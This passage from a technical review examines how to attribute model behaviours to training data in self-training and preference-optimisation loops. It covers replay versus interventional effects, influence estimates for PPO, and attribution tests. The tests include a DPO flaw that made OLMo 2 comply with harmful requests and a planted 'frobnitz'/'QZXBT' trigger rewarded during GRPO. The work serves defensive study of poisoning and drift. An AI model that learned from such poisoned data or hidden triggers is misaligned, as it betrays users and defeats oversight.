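$$\mathrm{GDI}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}}$$

Each component compares current responses with those at the start. The semantic component measures the distance between numerical representations of their meaning, and the distributional component compares the spread of those representations across many responses. The structural component compares features such as length and lists, and the lexical component compares word frequencies. The researchers fitted the weights to human judgements of drift on a small calibration set and chose 0.44 as the alarm threshold.

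They tested the index with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, over up to 20 cycles. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.354. In each cycle, they prompted the model to improve its previous answer, and they describe no update to its parameters, so the threshold would need to be recalibrated before anyone used it on a series of trained models. The results also need caution because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

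The verbal habit would barely change an index like this, even if every response acquired it. If the habit replaces one word in a 200-word response, the lexical component changes by at most about 0.005 bits. Its weight of 0.12 reduces that to 0.0006, compared with an alarm threshold of 0.44. Intended improvements, however, do raise the index. In the coding tasks, average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 while the answers moved away from the originals. Because the index measures distance from the starting point, it cannot separate the better code from any unwanted change that came with it.

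The index cannot identify causes either. Sahoo and colleagues note that their detectors may miss misalignment already present in the starting model, since they only measure departures from that model. A biased judge, a batch of swapped labels or a reference model that carried an old mistake forward could also all produce the same high score. To tell these apart, an investigator would have to change one of them and rerun the later rounds.

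## What removing one piece of data means when later data depend on it

Suppose an investigator suspects that a judge's bias in round 1 gave the finished model a verbal habit. To test this, the investigator can correct the round-1 labels and train again, but must then choose the training data for round 2. They could reuse the logged responses, which the original model wrote, or have the corrected model generate new ones, which would be different. Both are reasonable ways to test what would have happened without the bias, and they can give very different answers.

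### A worked example with two rounds

The small model of a verbal habit from the previous section shows the problem. Each round changes the share of responses with the habit from $p$ to $p + p(1-p)(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the probability that the judge keeps the response with the habit when only one of a pair has it. If the habit starts in 10% of responses and $q$ is 0.75, the share rises to 14.5% after round 1 and 20.7% after round 2.

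Suppose the investigator makes the labels unbiased in round 1 only, by setting $q$ to 0.5. The share then stays at 10% in that round. If the corrected model writes new responses for round 2 and the judge applies its usual bias to them, the share ends at 14.5% instead of 20.7%. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is the interventional effect of the biased round-1 labels, meaning the effect when the altered model generates all the later data anew.

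The replay effect is calculated with the logged round-2 data unchanged, and its size depends on how each round builds on the one before. If training continues from the previous round's weights, the simplest assumption is that the logged data add the same 6.2 points as they did originally. The corrected model then ends at 16.2%, so the round-1 labels account for 4.5 points. If each round instead trains a fresh copy of the initial model on the latest kept responses, the copy learns to show the habit 20.7% of the time, because the habit appears in 20.7% of the kept responses in the log. This is true regardless of what happened in round 1, so the replay effect is zero.

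| Round-2 data after the correction | How round 2 starts | Final share | Effect of the round-1 bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, from the corrected model | Either way | 14.5% | 6.2 points |
| Logged | Previous round's weights | 16.2% | 4.5 points |
| Logged | Fresh copy of the initial model | 20.7% | None |

The effect of zero is correct if the round-2 log is held fixed. Each round trains a fresh copy of the model, so the round-1 labels affect the final model only by changing what enters that log. But an auditor who deleted round 1 from a complete archive and retrained on the rest would wrongly conclude that the labels that started the growth had no effect on it.

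Adding percentage points is an assumption. In the ideal solution for DPO with a moving reference, each round multiplies the odds of a response instead. If the logged round-2 data multiply the odds of the habit by about 1.54, as in the original run, the corrected model ends at 14.6%. The replay effect is then 6.1 points, almost the same as the interventional effect.

The size of the effect also depends on when the investigator measures it. If the loop continues with the same biased judge, the interventional effect of the round-1 labels grows to 12.5 points after six rounds. After ten rounds, it has shrunk to 4.1 points, because the habit is nearly saturated with or without the early bias. Replay with added percentage points gives 4.5 points whenever the effect is measured.

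### Replay and intervention defined

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines both effects for any learner whose data depend on its earlier updates. It multiplies one item's contribution to the update in round $t$ by $1+\epsilon$. The actual run has $\epsilon=0$. Setting $\epsilon=-1$ removes that contribution, but the item still occurred and remains in the record.

Write $h$ for everything that happened up to and including round $t$, and $c$ for one possible sequence of later data. Let $F_\epsilon(h,c)$ be the behaviour of the final model after training on $h$ and $c$, and let $Q_\epsilon(c\mid h)$ be the probability that a run with that weight produces $c$. In slightly simplified notation, the two effects of removal are

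$$\Delta^{\text{rep}}(h,c)=F_{-1}(h,c)-F_0(h,c)$$

$$\Delta^{\text{int}}(h)=\sum_c Q_{-1}(c\mid h)\,F_{-1}(h,c)-\sum_c Q_0(c\mid h)\,F_0(h,c)$$

Both effects are negative when removing the item reduces the behaviour, so the interventional effect in the example is $-6.2$ points. The example corrects a whole round of labels instead of removing one item, but using unbiased labels has the same result as skipping the round, since either would leave the habit at 10%.

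The definition holds everything fixed through round $t$ and leaves later rounds random. Fixing the later data too would give replay instead of the interventional effect. If less were fixed, the result would average over other possible outcomes of round $t$ and would no longer be about this particular item.

Rege then splits the effect of a small change in weight with the product rule:

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\sum_c Q_\epsilon F_\epsilon\;\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=\sum_c Q_0\,\frac{dF_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}+\sum_c \frac{dQ_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}F_0$$

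The sum containing the change in $F$ is the replay effect, averaged over the later data that the original run could have produced. The sum containing the change in $Q$ is a correction for the change in which later data arise. The same algebra works for complete removal:

$$\Delta^{\text{int}}=\sum_c Q_0\,(F_{-1}-F_0)+\sum_c (Q_{-1}-Q_0)\,F_{-1}$$

When the rounds in the example add percentage points, expected replay contributes $-4.5$ and the correction contributes $-1.7$. The correction is needed because the altered model gives the biased judge fewer habitual responses to favour, so round 2 adds 4.5 points instead of 6.2. With fresh copies, expected replay contributes nothing and the correction is the full $-6.2$.

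The correction is zero if the removal doesn't change the probabilities of later data, as with a fixed dataset, or if every possible sequence of later data leads to the same final behaviour.

The interventional effect is an average over possible futures, and one regenerated run samples only one of them. The resulting chance variation matters little when the cause is large, such as a whole round of labels, but it hides the effect of a single label. Suppose each round of the example has 5,000 pairs and the investigator flips one round-1 label, so that the judge keeps the response without the habit. The expected final share falls by about 0.03 points, but chance in round 2 alone moves the actual share by about 0.6 points. Detecting the difference at two standard errors would take roughly 3,600 regenerated runs of each version, unless the investigator could reuse the same random draws in both.

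### What replay cannot reveal

Replaying more sequences of later data is not enough, in general, to determine the interventional effect. Rege proves that this is true even for an investigator who knows the probability of every such sequence in the original run and, for each one, exactly how the final model would respond to any change in the item's weight.

His proof uses a toy learner with two rounds. The first update leaves the learner in state $\theta=0$ in the actual run and in state $\theta=\epsilon$ when the weight changes. The second round produces a single piece of data, which is 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, where the constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the data depend on the learner's state. The final model copies this piece of data.

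In the actual run $\theta$ is 0, so both outcomes have a probability of one half whatever $\gamma$ is. If the outcome is held fixed, changing the first update has no effect, because the final model copies the outcome. No replay's result therefore depends on $\gamma$. But removing the first update lowers the chance of ending at 1 from 50% to about 12% if $\gamma=2$, and raises it to about 88% if $\gamma=-2$.

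Replay gives no information about how the data would change if the model were different. If the training code and weights survive, an investigator can build that model and sample from it. The theorem limits what people can learn from records alone, but they can learn more by running new experiments.

Replay can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Rege shows this with a two-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options and sees whether its choice is rewarded. Let $p$ be the probability that it chooses option A. When A is chosen and rewarded, the update adds $\eta/p$ to the log-odds of choosing A, where $\eta$ is the step size. When B is chosen and rewarded, the update subtracts $\eta/(1-p)$. A rewarded choice therefore changes the log-odds more when it was less likely.

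The learner starts with $p$ at 25%, chooses A and receives a reward, which takes $p$ to 50%. For round 2, take a step size of 2 and suppose that A always pays and B pays 95% of the time. Working through the update rule gives these averages for the final probability of A:

- 51.2% in the original run;
- 51.7% if the first update is absent and the learner replays the original round-2 choices;
- 27.5% if the first update is absent and the learner chooses again.

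Replay makes the first success look slightly harmful to A, when it made A far more likely. If the log records that the learner chose A in round 2, replaying that choice gives a learner at 25%, without the first success, a larger push than a learner at 50%, with it. The learner without the first success therefore ends up slightly more likely to choose A. But a learner at 25% would choose A only half as often in round 2, and replay doesn't account for this.

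The paper's main text attributes the reversal to a first reward of zero, but under the update rule a reward of zero changes nothing, so the version in the proof is more reliable. The proof also requires a round-2 step size above 1. At $p=50\%$, the step in this example multiplies the odds by about 55, which is far larger than a normal step in training a language model. A whole round contains many steps, though, so the example is more a warning about large changes between rounds than about single updates.

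### When replay comes close

With gentler updates the two effects converge. For the two-armed bandit, Rege bounds the gap between the interventional effect and expected replay, for small changes in the item's weight, by

$$\frac{L\,(T-t)}{16\,c^3}\;\eta_t\,\big(\eta_{t+1}+\dots+\eta_T\big)$$

Here $T$ is the last round, $\eta_s$ is the learning rate in round $s$, and $L$ limits how steeply the measured behaviour can change with $p$. The bound requires $p$ to stay between $c$ and $1-c$ and every learning rate to be at most $c/(1-c)$.

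If the learning rate is a constant $\eta$, the bound is proportional to $\eta^2$, whereas the replay effect is roughly proportional to $\eta$. Halving the learning rate therefore makes replay more accurate relative to the size of the effect. But the bound also grows with the square of the number of later rounds, so halving the learning rate and then training for twice as many rounds leaves the bound unchanged.

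The guarantee also becomes uninformative quickly. With $c=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bound after only two later rounds is as large as the largest replay effect the proof allows. This is a worst case, so the real gap may be much smaller. The condition on $p$ is a further obstacle for language models, because any particular long response has a tiny probability and $c^3$ is in the denominator. The result gives some reason to expect replay to work better with small updates and few later rounds, but it does not guarantee that replay is accurate for a language model.

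Rege also defines a compromise between the two effects. The altered learner influences the data for the next $L$ rounds ($L$ now being a number of rounds), and after that the data follow the unaltered learner's probabilities. With $L=0$ this is expected replay, and with $L=T-t$ it is the full interventional effect. The error is the sum of the contributions from the rounds left out. A small $L$ takes little computation, but it would miss much of the effect in the verbal-habit loop, where the consequences of round 1 keep growing until round 6.

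### When records are enough

There is an important case in which someone can recover the interventional effect from data that the original process generated. Suppose each piece of data consists of a context $x$, an action $a$ and a reward $r$, with a probability that factors as

$$D(x\mid \text{past})\;\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\;P(r\mid x,a,\text{past})$$

Only the policy $\pi_\theta$ depends on the learner's parameters. If the altered learner has parameters $\theta'_s$ in round $s$ where the original had $\theta_s$, the factors $D$ and $P$ cancel when one compares the two runs:

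$$\frac{Q_{-1}(c\mid h)}{Q_0(c\mid h)}=\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\theta'_s}(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s\mid x_s)}$$

Weighting the original data by this ratio lets them serve as a sample from the altered run. The method requires the policy's probabilities and the exact update rule, which is used to calculate the altered parameters along each logged sequence. It also requires that the original run could have generated anything the altered learner could, which may not hold if the sampling settings exclude unlikely words.

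The two-round example shows how the reweighting works. Of 10,000 logged round-2 pairs, about 210 have the habit in both responses, 2,480 in one and 7,310 in neither. The judge kept the habitual response in 1,860 of the 2,480 mixed pairs. The corrected model uses the habit 10% of the time instead of 14.5%, so a pair with two habitual responses gets a weight of about 0.476 and a mixed pair gets 0.726. The kept responses with the habit then count as $210\times0.476+1{,}860\times0.726$, or about 1,450 out of 10,000. Reweighting therefore gives the same 14.5% that new data would have given, without the need to generate any.

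This shortcut works because the final share is an average over pairs. In general, a model depends on all its later data together, so the weight must apply to the whole sequence. The theorem therefore assumes known probabilities for every sequence the original process could produce, but a developer normally has only one logged run. With 1,000 responses in round 2, the weights would vary so much that, by the usual measure of effective sample size, it would take about 11 million logged runs to match one new run, so regenerating the data would take far less computation.

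Rege works with abstract learners, so applying these results to self-training is an inference. In a loop with a file of prompts and a fixed judge, the prompts correspond to $D$ and the judge to $P$. Both cancel, so the investigator doesn't need the judge's weights. In self-rewarding training, the policy is also the judge, so $P$ depends on $\theta$. If the policy also writes its own prompts, $D$ depends on $\theta$ too. Rege proves that when the contexts or rewards depend on the learner in an unknown way, even complete knowledge of the original run's probabilities is not enough to determine the interventional effect.

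Suppose that in the verbal-habit example the policy judged its own responses in round 2, with $q=0.75$. A policy without the round-1 bias would have been a slightly different judge. The log does not contain that judge's preferences, so it is compatible with different values of $q$ for that judge. If that $q$ were 0.65, the habit would have ended at 12.7%, and the round-1 bias would account for 8.0 points. If it were 0.85, the habit would have ended at 16.3%, and the bias would account for 4.4 points.

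Saved checkpoints help because the impossibility result applies only when the dependence is unknown. A developer who has the starting checkpoint, the round-1 data and the training code can repeat round 1 with the correction to get the altered judge. Given the original grading prompt, that judge can score the logged round-2 responses, and the saved copy of the original judge gives the probabilities of the original labels. The developer can then treat judging as one more action with a known probability and include its ratio in the product above. The same approach works for prompts the policy wrote. In practice, it will often be simpler to let the altered model run the next round.

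### Following one update through later rounds

Regenerating data for every suspect item takes too much compute, so researchers have looked for an approximation. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives one for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that takes several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts before collecting another.

In each round the policy has two jobs. It generates the rollouts, and it is the model that the gradient steps change. Write $\theta_{t,0}$ for its parameters at the start of round $t$, when it generates the data, and $\theta_{t,j}$ for those after the $j$-th step. Then

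$$\theta_{t,j}=\theta_{t,j-1}-\eta\,g(\theta_{t,j-1},\,\theta_{t,0})$$

where $g(\theta,\beta)$ is the average gradient of the loss at parameters $\theta$ on data from a policy with parameters $\beta$.

Now remove a fraction $\epsilon$ of one sample $z$ from one step, and let $\Delta$ be the rate at which the parameters change with $\epsilon$. Immediately after that step,

$$\Delta=\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

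where $\ell$ is the loss on a sample and $b$ is the number of samples in the step. Removing the sample simply takes back its share of the movement. For the steps of every later round, the chain rule gives

$$\Delta_{t,j}=(I-\eta H)\,\Delta_{t,j-1}+B\,\Delta_{t,0}$$

The matrix $H$ contains the average second derivatives of the loss. The term with $H$ describes the optimisation path, which is how the change in parameters carries through later updates when the data stay the same. The term with $B$ describes the sampling path, which is how the changed policy generates different data and so receives different updates.

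To calculate $B$, one has to find out how the average gradient changes when the data come from a slightly different policy. A sampled response has no derivative, but the probability of sampling it does:

$$\nabla_\beta\sum_x P(x\mid\beta)\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x)=\sum_x P(x\mid\beta)\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x)\,\nabla_\beta\log P(x\mid\beta)^{\top}$$

We can estimate $B$ by averaging over the rollouts the run collected and multiplying by $-\eta$. This avoids differentiating through sampling, but it adds some noise.

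The estimated effect of removal on a behaviour $f$ is the dot product of $\Delta$ at the end of training with the gradient of $f$. This estimates the replay effect if $B$ is left out and the interventional effect if $B$ is kept. If $H$ and $B$ are both zero, the estimate reduces to a dot product of two gradients, much like a single term of TracIn. Liu and colleagues calculate the scores for all the samples in one pass, working backwards from the final model, but this requires the parameters and samples from every step.

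Whether a sample appears helpful or harmful can depend on how many rounds its effect is measured over. In a simulated moon-landing task, researchers found that some actions that stabilised the lander looked harmful when measured over one round but proved beneficial over several.

They also prove that, after $n$ further rounds, the sampling path contributes at most $e^{\alpha}n^{\alpha}-1$ times an upper limit on the optimisation path. Here $\alpha$ grows with the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the sensitivity of the data to the policy. After ten rounds, the factor is 39% with $\alpha=0.1$ but more than 400% with $\alpha=0.5$, so the theorem guarantees a small sampling path only when $\alpha$ is already small. It also assumes that the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of rounds since the removed sample, so the schedule would have to restart for each sample.

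### How much the sampling path adds

Liu and colleagues' main test used two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, that learn to move. They trained each for two rounds and drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 training samples. For each subset, they removed the samples and retrained 32 times, with the altered policy collecting new rollouts. They then correlated the average change in a validation loss with the sum of the estimated effects. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, and their standard errors.

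| Estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| Optimisation path only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| Both paths | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

Adding the sampling path made almost no difference. If that were true in general, a developer could use the logged data, ignore how removing one piece would have changed the later data, and lose very little.

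However, the correlations are low. Even the better estimates predict only a small part of the differences between subsets, so there could be a substantial effect that the sampling term fails to capture. The term also includes only the policy's probability of an action in a given situation, not the policy's influence on which situations arise. This could matter a lot for a walking robot, because a small change in gait leads to different positions later. Retraining on each subset twice, once with the logged rollouts and once with new ones, and comparing the results would test the effect of changed data more directly.

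Two rounds also leave little opportunity for effects through the sampling path, because only samples from round 1 can alter later data, and they can alter only round 2's. In the verbal-habit loop, the interventional effect and replay with added percentage points differed by 1.7 points after two rounds and 8.0 after six.

Liu and colleagues also found a counterexample. On FrozenLake, a small navigation game, they removed single samples and let the later data change. The estimate that included both the optimisation and sampling paths correlated at 0.687 with the measured effects, compared with 0.461 for the optimisation path alone and 0.538 for TracIn. The standard errors of the two lower figures are about 0.16, so the ranking is uncertain, but this is some evidence that the sampling path can matter even over two rounds.

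To explain the difference, the researchers multiply the learning rate by a measure of the data's sensitivity to the policy, then divide by the curvature of the loss. The result for FrozenLake is about 500 times that for HalfCheetah and 18,000 times that for Ant. Most of this contrast comes from dividing by the curvature, but the theorem's $\alpha$ does not divide by it. Without that division, FrozenLake's figure is about ten times each of the other two. The researchers say it is an open question when the sampling path dominates.

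For self-training loops, the most important restriction is that PPO inherits its weights from round to round. If each round restarts from the same initial weights, the altered and original runs start training at the same point, and the $H$ term carries nothing between rounds. Only the data differ, so the entire effect comes through the sampling path. In the two-round example, replay showed no effect in this case. Many of Roe and colleagues' experiments restarted this way, and an investigator who relied on the optimisation path there would miss every influence from an earlier round.

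Self-judging adds another route. In the control tasks, the simulator's rules and rewards do not depend on the policy's parameters. In a self-training loop, the log-probability of a logged item is the sum of the log-probabilities of its prompt, its responses and its label. With outside prompts and a fixed judge, only the responses contribute to $B$. When the policy also judges, the label contributes too, and so does the prompt if the policy writes it. This is inferred from the formula, and the robot experiments cannot show how large the label and prompt contributions would be. The recursive self-distillation experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest they might be large, because compliance with unsafe requests rose only when the teacher changed along with the student.

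Liu and colleagues tried their method on a language model using only the optimisation path, so the trial does not establish how much the sampling path matters for text. Even estimates that ignore the sampling path are hard to validate on language models. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, traces much of the apparent signal to confounds.

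## How well attribution methods find the responsible data

An attribution method ranks training data by their estimated responsibility for a behaviour. The ranking is useful only if changing the top-ranked data alters the behaviour more than changing other data would. Researchers have tested this most directly on stored preference pairs, which stay the same during training. For data that a policy generates as it learns, most tests cover one or a few rounds, and the results are harder to interpret.

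### Ranking stored preference pairs

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a flaw that nobody had planted. The study used OLMo 2 7B, a model from AllenAI, which publishes its training data and checkpoints. To build the 378,341 preference pairs for the DPO stage, AllenAI sampled responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. Each pair combined the best response to a prompt, labelled as chosen, with a random one of the others, labelled as rejected. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Without the instruction it still refused, and before DPO it almost always refused both versions.

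Their method uses activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads text. Take a prompt $x^*$ to which the model responded with $y_0$ before DPO and $y_1$ afterwards. The researchers feed both responses to the model from before DPO, average the activations at one layer over each response, and subtract one average from the other. They do the same with the chosen and rejected responses of every training pair:

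$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(x^*,y_1)-\bar a(x^*,y_0),\qquad v_{\text{pair}}=\bar a(x,y_w)-\bar a(x,y_l)$$

A pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which ranges from $-1$ for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the new behaviour differs from the old. The score does not estimate how far the pair moved the model, partly because it ignores the weight $w$ in the DPO gradient.

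The researchers found the flaw without looking for it. They scored a random sample of real users' prompts against a random sample of training pairs, then grouped the prompts and pairs with similar score patterns. One group showed that the model had learned to bold section titles, and another showed that it had learned to give longer replies to greetings. A third group linked harmful prompts containing detailed instructions to pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. A person still had to read each group to identify what its members had in common.

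To target this behaviour, the researchers had Grok 4.1 write 8,000 prompts. They kept 150 on which only the post-DPO model gave a harmful answer, and only when the prompt included an added instruction. They then averaged the 150 behaviour vectors into a single vector. Adding twice this vector to the pre-DPO model's activations raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 29% when the requests included an added instruction, but had little effect when they did not.

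They then edited the highest-ranked pairs, retrained from the checkpoint before DPO, and sampled 100 responses to each of 120 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.63% with the original data.

| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
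| Activation similarity | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity, as rated by a judge model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the activation method ranked highest, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Switching the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but switching them in 30,000 random pairs produced nearly half that reduction. Switching also lowered scores on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever ranking the researchers used.

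The confidence intervals, roughly half a point or less either way, cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The results for the three random removals range from 6.67% to 8.18%, so retraining may add more variation than the intervals show. The difference between 2.86% and 3.61% could be chance, but the drop from 7.63% to 2.86% looks too large to be chance.

This cause was also fairly easy to see in the data. A judge model that only compared the toxicity of the two responses in each pair did better than the activation method at picking the first 3,000 pairs to remove. The activation method has a clearer advantage in cost. It ranks the whole dataset for about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

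Xiao and Aranguri also looked for the source of the bad pairs and found that some of the 20 models had written far more than their share of the chosen responses in the top 3,000 pairs. Dropping all the data from the four most over-represented models reduced harmful responses to 2.33%, or to 1.17% with a variant of the ranking. A developer could drop a model's data in this way without judging individual pairs.

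The study covers one harmful behaviour in one model family. It also avoids the main difficulty of a self-training loop, because all the preference pairs existed before DPO began. An investigator could apply the method to each round of iterative DPO, but the scores would not include a pair's effect on the responses generated in later rounds.

### Predicting what DPO will amplify

If chosen responses differ consistently from rejected ones, a developer can try to predict the effect of training before it happens. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) do this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or a table. The researchers group features that often occur together, and separately group preference pairs whose responses contain similar features.

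For pair $i$ and feature group $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ be the share of the group's features that are active only in the chosen response, minus the share active only in the rejected one. The prediction for a group of pairs $B_k$ is

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\mathbb{E}_{i\in B_k}[u_{i,m}]-\mathbb{E}_{i\notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

A large positive value suggests that training on these pairs will strengthen the features in group $m$. Subtracting the average for all other pairs removes differences found throughout the dataset, such as chosen responses being longer.

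The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the OLMo 3 models. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and compared the changes in features with the predictions. The fit was close, with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. A second version of the method predicts how responses to a given type of prompt will change. Its $R^2$ was only 0.58, perhaps because each type often made up about 0.1% of the data. This version is more relevant to narrow habits. Both figures come from prompts like those the model trained on, so they don't show how well the predictions hold for other kinds of prompts.

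The research comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that has a commercial interest in presenting the predictions as reliable because its product, Silico, includes the technique. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, the post announcing the research, Goodfire gives only the higher figure and invites readers to sign up for Silico.

The method did find surprising material. Some pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests framed as fiction, and the models became less safe after DPO. In another group, which a developer would be unlikely to write a test for in advance, the chosen responses were fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die.

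Finding such pairs does not show how much they contributed. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four narrow behaviours: flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions, and invented links to sensitive resources. Their best interventions reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. After they filtered out fan-fiction pairs by searching for text patterns, DPO still strengthened that behaviour somewhat. They found a larger group of similar examples in the fine-tuning data used before DPO, so the preference pairs may have amplified a tendency the model already had.

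Related habits are also hard to separate. When the researchers intervened against one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used fewer emojis and tables as well. A successful intervention may therefore remove a broader style, so it is weak evidence about which data caused a particular habit.

In a test with a known cause, the researchers rewrote examples for 5% of the prompts at each training stage so that the responses mentioned goblins. About half of the trained model's responses then mentioned goblins, and four interventions greatly reduced this. According to the paper, the researchers built their detector from examples of the trait they had planted, so the test shows that they could suppress a known trait but is weaker evidence that they would have discovered it. The post describes the result as both identifying and fixing the problem.

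### Scoring the data from the current round

When a policy generates its own data, Hu and colleagues attribute each round's change only to that round's records. In a control task, a record is one action in one situation, with its reward and estimated advantage. A record's score is the sum of gradient dot products over the round's steps, as in TracIn, so the main decision is which target $f$ to use.

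The attribution target for explaining a particular action $a$ in situation $s$ is $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. In a driving simulation, this target was used to trace how a car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records linked slowing down to a positive advantage, whatever the situation. Later, they came from situations similar to the one being explained.

To explain the policy's general success, they use

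$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_k}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy at the start of round $k$ and $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage. When filtering data, they save computation by taking all the gradients at the start of the round. Setting aside the auxiliary terms in the PPO loss, record $i$ then pushes the parameters in the direction $g_i=\hat A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$. The gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$ is the average of these pushes, so the score is proportional to

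$$g_i\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

A record scores well if it pushes the policy in the same direction as the round's data as a whole. Many of the lowest-scoring records contained errors. In the game FrozenLake, for example, their advantage estimates often had the opposite sign to more accurate estimates from repeated simulation.

Hu and colleagues then removed low-scoring records in every round before training on the rest. Across their control tasks, the policy needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Random removal did worse than ordinary training, so the benefit did not come from using less data. But removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some, probably because the effects of individual records do not simply add up.

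They also applied the filter to GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older language model, while training it to produce less toxic text. Here each record was a prompt with a whole response. The filter removed about half the records, and the model outperformed ordinary training in less than half as many rounds. Total running time fell to about a quarter.

These experiments show that the scores help a policy learn, but not that they find the cause of a trait. The return target takes the rewards as given, so if a biased judge rewards a verbal habit, a response that teaches the habit can score highly because it helps the policy satisfy the judge. To trace the habit, an investigator would have to use its probability as the target, which the filtering experiments did not test.

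The scores also leave out a record's effect on the next round's data, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation.

Liu and colleagues use a longer window in a filter called RINSE. They train normally for up to five rounds, score each sample by its estimated effect on the last policy, and discard the worst. Then they return to the first checkpoint and retrain on the remaining logged data. This is a form of replay, because the retrained policies don't generate new responses within the window. They limit the window's length because the logged data become less suitable as the retrained policies diverge from the originals.

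On the same toxicity task, RINSE reached given levels of toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' filter. If both ratios are close to those minimums, the older filter was about one and a half times as fast as ordinary training, well below the fourfold gain reported in its original paper. However, the two groups used different versions of PPO and measured speed differently. RINSE can account for effects over several rounds, but like the older filter, it was designed to improve training, not to explain a particular trait.

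### A planted cause in reinforcement learning

Nautiyal, an independent researcher, created BehaviorTrace to test attribution against a known cause. The planted behaviour is to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ten examples, then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts received a bonus reward if they contained QZXBT. A good attribution method should rank the rollouts that received the bonus above the rest.

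Retraining supports the claim that such rollouts cause the behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, Nautiyal removed the boosted rollouts in three runs with different random seeds. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect in any run. Without the boosted rollouts, the model in the first run still produced the word on about 65% of the prompts, because the supervised examples had already taught it the association. The earlier set-up applied the bonus throughout training, so it is not an exact check on the main experiment.

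In the main experiment, each method selected as many rollouts as had received a bonus. Precision is the share of those selections that were correct. The table gives the results for the three seeds, first for the whole run and then only for the early steps that changed the model.

| Ranking | Whole run | Early steps that changed the model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the gradient for QZXBT | 0.404, 0.383, 0.421 | 0.473, 0.451, 0.460 |
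| TracIn at saved checkpoints | 0.402, 0.392, 0.413 | 0.472, 0.452, 0.452 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422, 0.396, 0.385 | 0.466, 0.465, 0.450 |
| Random | 0.087, 0.100, 0.081 | 0.475, 0.476, 0.443 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094, 0.094, 0.086 | 0.472, 0.468, 0.432 |

Over the whole run, the targeted methods achieve more than four times the precision expected by chance, but ranking by gradient size alone does about as well, even though that ranking uses no information about QZXBT. In GRPO, a group of rollouts produces no update if all its rewards are equal, and the bonus often made them unequal. A large gradient can therefore mark a step in which the bonus was active without showing what the bonus rewarded.

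Every method performed close to chance within the early steps that changed the model. All the rollouts in a step shared one recorded gradient, so the methods could not separate them. Even a perfect ranking of steps would have had a precision of only 0.55 to 0.58. A baseline modelled on Hu and colleagues' local approach found none of the boosted rollouts in the whole run, because it selected rollouts from a late part of training.

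Nautiyal next calculated a gradient for each response separately. The logs held hashes instead of text, so this test used new responses from a saved checkpoint, 82% to 93% of which contained QZXBT. Nautiyal tested whether each method ranked a response with the word above one without it from the same group, which a random ranking would do half the time. Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, did at least as well as every gradient method in the same sample. Because the model now usually used QZXBT, it assigned lower probability to responses without the word.

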